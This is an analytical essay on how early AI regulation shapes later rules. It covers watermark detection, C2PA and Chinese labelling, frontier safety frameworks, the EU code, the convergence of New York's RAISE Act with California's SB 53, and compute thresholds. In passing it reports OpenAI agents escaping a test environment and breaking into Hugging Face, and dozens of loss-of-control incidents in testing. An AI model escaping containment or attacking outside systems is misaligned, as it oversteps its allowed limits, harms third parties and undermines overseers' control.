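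Ordinary text should be about 50% green. If a 200-word watermarked text is 65% green, it has 130 green words, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1 (the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the excess is more than four standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 20-word text, 65% is 13 green words, compared with 10 expected. That excess is only 1.3 standard deviations, which happens often by chance. A text watermark is therefore of little use on a short post, and rewriting a longer text gradually removes it. A law can't remove these limits, which helps explain why Article 50 includes the phrase "as far as technically feasible" and why California left text out.

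### What global services did

Most of the common design is older than the laws. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded C2PA in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and published a first specification in January 2022. The Commission's proposal would have required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it did not require machine-readable marks in AI output. Legislators added that requirement during the negotiations.

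Companies adopted content marking later. In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House they would develop ways to mark AI-made content. Google DeepMind launched SynthID the next month. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in February 2024, TikTok started reading them on uploads that May, and by then Meta had said it would label images on its platforms when it detected other companies' marks. These steps were voluntary, since none of the companies had a binding duty to mark AI images in Europe or the United States at the time.

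The coming EU law may still have encouraged the companies, since negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before OpenAI's change. But the companies were choosing among existing methods, which the laws then described. The AI Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of origin as suitable techniques, and California's law refers companies to widely accepted industry standards. This fits the view that lawmakers write down existing practice.

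China, by contrast, required labels before it standardized their format. Its rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, ByteDance's Douyin published its own specification for watermarks and metadata that May, and a national standard made one format compulsory in 2025. That format isn't Content Credentials, so a platform abroad that checks only for Content Credentials will miss the Chinese record in a file.

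As with recommendation switches, ByteDance shows the split most clearly. Douyin applies the Chinese labels, and TikTok uses Content Credentials. A file's metadata can hold both records, and ByteDance has the engineers to write both, but it has no reason to add the Chinese one where nobody reads it. For the same reason, China's deadline for machine-readable labels, the first binding one, had little influence on products elsewhere. The lettering requirement didn't spread abroad either, presumably because few customers want text across their pictures.

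The voluntary system had a large gap on the platforms' side. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. The makers of AI tools had marked the content, but the platforms mostly ignored or removed the mark. California's amended law requires large platforms to detect such data and show it to users from 1 January 2027. A platform that builds a tool to do this for Californians will be able to use it on any file from anywhere. It could turn the tool on for everyone or, as with the tracking rules, leave it off where the law doesn't apply.

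The EU's rule could change the common design in one respect, by making companies that relied on metadata alone add a watermark. A service, like the chip suppliers that dropped lead, can't easily tell where its output will end up, so it has good reason to add the watermark everywhere. The best evidence would be services that added one shortly before 2 August 2026, or before 2 December for older systems, including for users in countries with no such rule.

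## Evidence from rules for the most capable models

Rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time, bind perhaps a dozen companies. Several of these companies already had safety policies, so the existence of such policies is weak evidence that the law had an effect. Better evidence comes from what the policies looked like once the first deadlines arrived, and from what New York did when California's law came before its own.

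### Promises with a date

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023 and lists five revisions since. Under such a policy, the developer names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a beginner real help towards a biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model for those abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed the idea. OpenAI adopted its own version, the Preparedness Framework, later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

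Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two, and that some companies also built filters like its own against bioweapon requests. The filters matter more than the policies here because they are part of the product. Anthropic switched its filters on in May 2025 and OpenAI did something similar that July, before any frontier law applied. But the EU's first deadline was only weeks away in July, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence from the law.

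In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They faced no fines for missing the date, but Meta and xAI both published first versions around then. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Z.ai had signed at Seoul under its old name, Zhipu AI. A public promise with a date got most of the large American developers to publish a framework, which is more than the first-deadline view predicts for a voluntary commitment.

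### Who signed the EU code

The Commission published a code of practice explaining how to meet the EU's duties on general-purpose models three weeks before those duties began to apply in August 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep standardised documentation of each model they distribute in the EU, including its technical details and data sets, except for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

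The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used enough computation. Developers of these models must write a safety and security framework, decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead with a model, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. They send the framework to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish a summary only if that helps manage the risks.

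A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign, as CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The Commission's list of signatories, published at the start of August, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but complained that the rules might slow AI in Europe.

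xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories.

Meta updated its own safety framework on 14 July 2025, four days before it announced that it would not sign the EU code. The companies that signed and the one that refused therefore all had roughly the same kind of safety document, and Meta's and xAI's objections were partly about copyright and training data. When Anthropic signed, it described the code's mandatory frameworks as building on its own policy. On safety, then, the code mostly recorded existing practice, but it did so in more detail, and others used the result. METR (2025) released a template framework that any developer could copy, based primarily on the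 EU code and only secondarily on the companies' voluntary policies.

### How New York's law came to match California's

When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, California's SB 53 was still a much smaller bill. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded it on 9 July using the advice of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill of Wiener's, SB 1047, the year before.

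Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The RAISE Act was still awaiting the signature of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. She signed it in December on the condition that legislators would amend it in the new year, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, almost three months after SB 53 took effect.

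The table compares the two versions of the RAISE Act with SB 53. The details of the rewrite come from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as rewritten | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $5 million in computing costs on one model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the rewritten act |
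| Harm in view | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same |
| Public documents | A safety and security protocol | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Same |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
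| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Cooley describes the definition of a frontier model as copied almost word for word from California's. The name of the main document also changed, from "safety and security protocol" to SB 53's "frontier AI framework".

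New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. It kept the 72-hour deadline from the original bill. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the law and can write further rules. California gave its agency no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The department has regulated banks' cybersecurity aggressively for almost a decade, so its rules could make the two laws diverge again. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs.

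New York's three-day reporting deadline is easy to add to a system built for California. A team that can investigate and report an incident in three days can also meet California's fifteen-day deadline, so a developer with one incident process will probably follow New York's deadline nationwide from January 2027. This fits the strictest-rule view, but only on a detail, because the two laws had already converged on nearly everything else.

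### Why New York copied

The first-deadline view predicts that later laws will reuse the first law's categories even where their drafters had chosen others. The rewrite fits this prediction, because New York's drafters had chosen different categories and the legislature had passed them. But three other explanations each account for part of what happened.

Industry lobbying is the most obvious explanation. Developers opposed the original bill, and in November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would spend money against Alex Bores, the assembly member who had sponsored it. Lobbying is a good explanation for the loss of the audit, the release ban and most of the fines. The whistleblower section was probably also lost to lobbying or bargaining rather than to copying California, since California's law has one.

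The other changes made New York's bill stricter, so lobbying for a weaker law doesn't explain them. The number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 to just over 50, which extends the law's reach. The rewrite also added a transparency report, which the original bill didn't require. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the original bill defined harm more narrowly, as a probable consequence of what the developer did that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The rewrite removed those limits, and its framework requirement covers governance in more detail than the old protocol did. A company lobbyist would have had little reason to ask for any of these changes on its own, but they make sense if somebody rewrote New York's bill using California's text as the starting point.

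The federal government gave Hochul another reason to bring New York's law closer to California's. On 11 December 2025, eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A law that matches California's is easier to defend as part of a common approach, and dropping the release ban made New York's law less burdensome. But Davis Wright Tremaine thinks both state laws could be prime targets, so copying SB 53 gave little protection. The Future of Privacy Forum considers New York's law more likely than California's to survive a constitutional challenge because it applies only to models developed or operated in New York, a limit that California's law lacks.

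Hochul's stated reason, given in a memorandum, was that the bill would impose broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". There are no grounds to doubt this, but it leaves open where the specifics should come from. She had a few weeks left to decide, and the quickest way to get them was to copy a statute already signed in another large state.

I think the lobbying and the federal order explain why New York's law became weaker, and SB 53 explains the form it took. Without SB 53, Hochul would probably still have demanded changes, but there is no obvious reason why a weaker RAISE Act would have used a $500 million revenue test or given its main document the same name as California's.

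It is less clear whether this is evidence about *application* dates. Hochul struck her deal with the legislature in December, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect, so New York copied a law that had been signed but did not yet apply. Developers were already preparing for that date, and similar laws in both states suited them, but nobody had experience of how SB 53 worked in practice. New York's legislature had passed its bill before California's did. If Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025, California's legislators would have been finishing SB 53 with New York's law already enacted, and they might have faced the pressure to match instead.

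The EU's rules also count against a simple version of the first-deadline view. The EU's duties on frontier developers applied before California's, but New York adopted none of their distinctive features, such as fines set as a share of turnover. Being first seems to have mattered among American states, where the same companies lobby in each capital and drafters can copy one another's text. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The report, which advises on how to carry out the law, expects California's early choices, such as which companies to cover, to shape the state's management of AI risks for years.

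### What the developers published

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a legal document that serves several governments, and each keeps its older voluntary policy separate. This is a bit different from what we would expect if one rule had set the design. In that case, companies should have written one document for that rule and reused it elsewhere.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 began to apply, although the EU's duties had already applied for several months and its maximum fines are much higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum is €600 million, against $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic described the document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

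This is partly because California requires large developers to publish the full framework, apart from redactions, while the EU mainly wants them to send it to the AI Office. Anthropic may have had a European document since 2025 that outsiders can't see. The dates are still consistent with a company that responds to penalties, because California could seek penalties before the EU could.

OpenAI (2026) released its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 began to apply and nine weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. The document names both laws. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California and, for the EU, the public summary of a safety and security framework written for the code. This implies a longer version that OpenAI doesn't publish.

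The parts of the OpenAI document come from different places:

- The definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, uses California's numbers.
- The four risk categories are the EU code's: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation.
- The document covers any model that meets either law's definition, although California's computing threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

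Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies facing rules that differ in kind to respond this way, with one product that meets the toughest requirement on each point. But this product is a document, which costs a developer less to produce than almost anything else it makes. OpenAI also put much less into manipulation, the part that only Europe requires. It defines three risk tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation, which it calls exploratory and thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. Anthropic's announcement of its own framework lists cyber attacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but doesn't mention manipulation.

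Both companies kept the voluntary policy separate from the legal one, and SB 53 gives them a good reason to. The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and to publish a justification when it materially changes that framework. Anthropic welcomed this, arguing that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments. But the law applies only to the compliance document. A company can still revise its voluntary policy as it chooses, and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The legal deadlines therefore led these companies to split one safety policy into a binding part and a part they can revise freely.

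The split has already caused a dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's legal framework commits it to sorting new models into risk tiers, but the reports it published with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't mention the tiers. They assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability at that framework's highest level, but the framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

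If Midas is right about the facts, the engineers went on testing models as they had before, and the document written for regulators described a process that the releases didn't show. That is how a company would behave if the law had reached its paperwork and not its development process. (The loss-of-control tiers are themselves mostly marked as exploratory, so the company had left itself some room.)

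### Enforcement since August 2026

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports that the AI Office can now order developers to fix problems, as well as demand information from them and fine them. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have drafted their documents and either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters some other way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

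The first serious incident had already happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

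So far the Commission has not gone beyond asking questions. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, whether any affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if needed. They pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check. Developers deciding how seriously to take the EU's deadline have seen letters and a public warning, but no fine.

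On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though apparently not under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers harm to rights the public shares. Neither that report nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions SB 53. It could still come in indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets the state point to breaches of other statutes. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's maximum, as well as OpenAI's profits from the practices and court orders to change them.

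Older law matters here because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. New York's version of the definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Nobody was hurt when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have gone with the earlier, stricter draft.

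OpenAI came to a similar view about the law, or at least said so. It had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its spokesman has since said, in response to the lawsuit, that every major lab faces the same problem and that the company has strengthened its safeguards.

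The suit could affect OpenAI's designs worldwide in a way that SB 53 has not. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. He wants a court to order the company to change how it develops and tests models. OpenAI could confine a notice or a filter to California, but it can't easily limit safer testing to Californians, because there is one model and it is tested once. An order about test environments would therefore affect every customer, even though it would rest on laws decades older than any AI rule.

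## What early rules do to later safety rules

California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws, apparently because SB 53 covers so few incidents. If legislators now widen SB 53, they will be amending a law that companies have already written documents and hired staff to comply with. A stricter law might be easier to pass because the definitions and the responsible agency already exist, or harder because companies will lobby to keep the rule they know.

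### Exemptions for existing systems

When a new duty starts, legislators usually exempt products already on the market, because companies designed them lawfully and customers depend on them. Article 111 of the EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to clarify that a company that lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the start date can keep selling copies of the same design without extra duties or certification.

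If the CV-sorting company first sells its tool to a European employer on 1 December 2027, it can later sell the same version to hundreds more without the Act's logs or technical documentation. A rival that makes its first sale there a day later has to meet every requirement.

The EU AI Act's exemption for systems launched before its rules take effect gives companies a reason to release even a rough version before the date. Afterwards it discourages improvement, because a significant design change brings in all the duties at once. The EU's postponement of the date also widened the exemption. Under the old dates, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start, but now it may never have to. The rush to launch is still only a prediction, since the date for hiring tools is a year away. The Act's bans apply to systems of any age.

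The exemptions differ mainly in when they end. The table compares those in the consolidated AI Act, which Eduverse reproduces, with an older American exemption for chemicals.

| What was already on the market | When the exemption ends |
| --- | --- |
| EU: systems that generate text, images, audio or video (marking duty) | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| EU: high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
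| EU: AI in the EU's own large databases | 31 December 2030 |
| EU: other high-risk systems | Only if the design changes significantly |
| US: industrial chemicals on sale when the 1976 law passed | No date until a 2016 reform, then one review at a time |

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could demand safety data on industrial chemicals and restrict the dangerous ones. *TSCA 2.0* (Schmidt, 2016) describes how the law effectively exempted about 62,000 chemicals already in use. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA first and hand over whatever health data it had. To require tests on an old one, the EPA had to write a rule, which it could justify only by showing from existing data that the chemical might be dangerous. For many chemicals, there was too little data to show this.

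By 2011 the EPA had issued rules to control nine chemicals, according to a university dean quoted by Schmidt. *EPA’s failure to properly implement TSCA puts lives at risk*, from the University of California, San Francisco's health research programme PRHE, says the agency regulated less than 1% of existing chemicals in forty years. The Congressional Research Service (2018) also found that the EPA had restricted few of the chemicals that were already in commerce before 1976.

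The law had other faults besides the exemption. In 1989 the EPA tried to ban products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency because it had not properly considered less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. The EPA never tried a comprehensive ban under that law again. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety a Sisyphean Journey*, put much of the blame on Congress, which never required the EPA to review the old chemicals.

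The 2016 reform removed the rule about less burdensome measures and let the EPA order tests without first showing a risk. It also required the agency to work through the backlog of existing chemicals left by forty years of exemption, with at least 20 evaluations under way at any time and up to three years for each. At that minimum pace, 1,000 chemicals would take 150 years. The reform alone could not clear the backlog. In a report to Congress, the EPA (2022) said it had finished only one of the first ten evaluations on time, and that funding for the programme had barely changed since before the reform.

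The comparison with chemicals has an important limit, because people can use the same solvent for fifty years, while developers replace their AI models within months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says Anthropic's own charts show unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the best one on sale. By the time the EU's exemption for general-purpose models ends in August 2027, few people will be using a model from before August 2025. The main exceptions are models whose weights people have downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them.

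Products built on models last longer than the models themselves. A ministry may keep a benefits system for a decade, and the Act gives systems like that some of the longest exemptions. The chemicals case is therefore a fair warning about high-risk systems in slow-moving organisations, but a weak one about frontier models.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

Frontier laws must define which models they cover, and most use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, which they can't do for a model's abilities.

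A threshold of 10²⁶ operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than that. The threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The department never finished that work, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then state legislators had started using the number. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million and would have let a state agency change the number from 2027. SB 53 kept 10²⁶ but left out that power. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's RAISE Act used 10²⁶ both before and after its rewrite. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put the number into a 2025 bill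 on testing advanced AI.

The EU's strictest duties on models apply above a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. California and New York didn't adopt this threshold, although it has been in law since 2024 and catches more models than theirs. This gives a little support to the view that first rules set the pattern, since American drafters chose the first number they had over a stricter one.

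The threshold of 10²⁶ operations began to look badly out of date in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of how its models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that many had used "considerably less", and adds that the count includes the later stages of training. One commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold.

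If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish one for a Claude model below the law's compute threshold, however capable the model is. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful developer could stop.

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had kept the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. California's explanation was that the harm wasn't serious enough to report, so a lower threshold might not have been enough. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10²⁵, even though this would probably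 affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

A lower threshold would go out of date too. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, below both the EU's and California's thresholds. At that rate, Anthropic's tenfold reduction would delay the problem by about two years.

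Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits partly by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan points out, this score doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Regulators would learn more that way, but they would need staff who can run the tests.

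### Standards that arrive late

The EU's standards bodies missed both deadlines and published their first harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026. The European Parliament reports that, as of that month, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers of these models to the code of practice, which doesn't bring the same legal presumption of compliance.

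Late standards have already helped to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Mistakes in the first standards could also spread, because the European Union says in the preamble to its amending regulation that future standards for AI inside regulated products should build on the Act's harmonised standards. Engineers working on medical devices would then inherit choices that a committee made for AI systems in general.

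The lack of a standard may be an advantage for the most capable models. The first standard took 41 months from request to publication. At that pace, a standard for frontier models that the Commission requested today would appear in May 2030, and it would probably describe the tests developers were running in 2027 or 2028. Experts wrote the code of practice in under a year and can revise it. Its drawbacks are that companies had a large part in writing it and that a developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did.

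### Federal proposals to override state laws

Early state laws can also provoke Congress into blocking state rules, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but still let them regulate how people use AI.

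The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, in the words of a document from Trahan's office, though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that states could no longer add to the rules if they proved too weak.

Parts of California's law, SB 53, would survive in the federal draft. Like SB 53, the draft covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and defines a catastrophe as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its penalties go further, with up to $1 million for each day of a violation. SB 53 gave federal drafters a starting point, but their proposal would stop California from improving its own law.

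This field changes a lot in three years. Three years before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Anthropic had not published its first safety policy and no government had proposed the 10²⁶ threshold.

A second proposal would override state laws but offer more in return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They were also discussing letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision that companies could challenge in court. No text had appeared by mid-September, and the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. If Congress passed something close to this, safety advocates would lose state laws that mostly require documents and gain a federal power to block releases, which no state has.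 Preemption would then help later safety rules, provided that the final bill kept that power.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the mix of state laws.

The chemicals law is a more hopeful precedent. While the federal law was failing, states passed their own, and a lawyer told Schmidt how hard it was for companies to follow ten state laws while selling in fifty states. Industry frustration helped bring companies into negotiations over the 2016 reform, which was stricter than the law it replaced. Preemption was the hardest part to negotiate and took three years. The compromise kept every state action from before 22 April 2016 and limited new ones. The House draft on AI would instead displace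 the laws of the states that acted first.

### The argument from climate policy

The best-developed case for starting with mild rules comes from research on climate policy. Many economists think a price on carbon is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments mostly began with subsidies and support for particular technologies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argue that these early policies made it easier for California and the EU to adopt a carbon price later, because they created industries that wanted emissions cuts to continue and made low-carbon technology cheaper.

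Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues turned the idea into a general model in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), with examples from Germany and California. Governments can identify what stands in the way of a stricter policy, such as high costs or a lack of trained officials, and choose early measures that remove it. The EU's carbon market, for example, began in 2005 with a three-year trial in which governments handed out too many free permits, and the price fell almost to zero. The trial was a poor way to cut emissions, but companies learned to measure and report what they emitted, and the EU used the same system when it later cut the number of permits and made electricity producers pay for them.

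Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* calls this process a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. A growing clean-energy industry supports more ambitious policy, which makes the industry grow further. The article also warns that subsidies become expensive as the groups that depend on them grow. Meckling and colleagues see a further risk that companies will capture excess profits and that early choices will become locked in. An interest group created by a mild policy may prefer to keep that policy, as website owners have with the cookie banner.

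It is harder to identify a counterpart to the solar industry in AI. A solar company sells more panels when climate policy gets stricter, but an AI developer usually gains nothing from a stricter safety rule. Auditors and testing organisations would gain, but they are tiny compared with the developers. Developers that already comply might want their rivals to have the same duties, which is consistent with Anthropic's support for a lower threshold. But Anthropic backed SB 53 before it applied, so the law didn't make it a supporter. OpenAI asked California for stronger safeguards only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the break-in is a more likely reason for that request than any experience of compliance.

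The argument about institutions has better evidence. The regulation that postponed the European Union's high-risk rules also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. The office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies' premises and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply with certain orders. Granting these powers would have been much harder if legislators had also had to create the office, staff it and agree where it belonged.

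Experience can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. Since February 2025 the AI Act had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In 2026 legislators reduced this to taking measures to help staff learn, and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. They cited feedback from companies and the burden on small firms. Colorado cut back its law before anyone had experience with it. Climate researchers describe a sequence that leads to stricter policy, but governments can use the same institutions and evidence to loosen policy.

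On balance, early rules seem to help later safety rules most through the offices they create and hinder them most through the definitions they set. A good office can apply later laws to newer models. A definition such as "more than 10²⁶ operations" determines which models the office may examine, and it stays the same while developers replace those models.

### Drafting rules that can change

Legislators can write a law so that they, or an agency, can correct it later without starting again.

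Review dates are the simplest way to keep early rules up to date. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing, and the EU added a ban on "nudifier" systems about two years after signing the Act. Public anger would probably have led to a ban anyway, but legislators could add it to an existing list that had its own penalties and enforcers. Reviews do less when the reviewers can only advise, as in California.

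**Adjustable thresholds** deal with the 10²⁶ problem directly. The AI Act lets the Commission change the EU's threshold as technology develops, and its drafters mentioned improvements in algorithms as a reason to do so. Parliament and the Council of member states each have three months to object, extendable to six. The 2026 amendments kept this procedure. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can withdraw it at any time. By comparison, postponing the high-risk rules took almost eight months from proposal to signature, even though legislators were hurrying.

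The Commission could also use this power to raise the threshold, for instance under pressure from developers or the US government. A changeable threshold makes it harder for companies to know which models a rule will cover, which weakens their reason to prepare early.

Rules that require a result do not lock a particular technique into law. Under the European Union's ban on nudifier systems, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This standard will therefore rise as methods improve, without an amendment.

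The chemicals law shows how a duty defined by its result can fail. It told the EPA to act against "unreasonable risk" but left the agency to prove the risk without the data to do so. For frontier AI, the equivalent question is whether a developer has to show that a model is safe enough or a regulator has to show that it isn't. Developers have the model, the test results and most of the experts, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the regulator is likely to fail as the asbestos ban did.

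End dates for exemptions are easy to include at the start and hard to add once companies rely on the exemption. The EU set them for public authorities and general-purpose models, but not for private high-risk systems. A common end date of August 2030 would have given hiring-tool suppliers almost three years after the duties start and removed most of the incentive to keep an old design unchanged. The same applies to preemption of state laws. The three-year limit in the House draft would let states act again if Congress did nothing more, though companies would have three years to argue for an extension. Congress could instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, which would need no end date.
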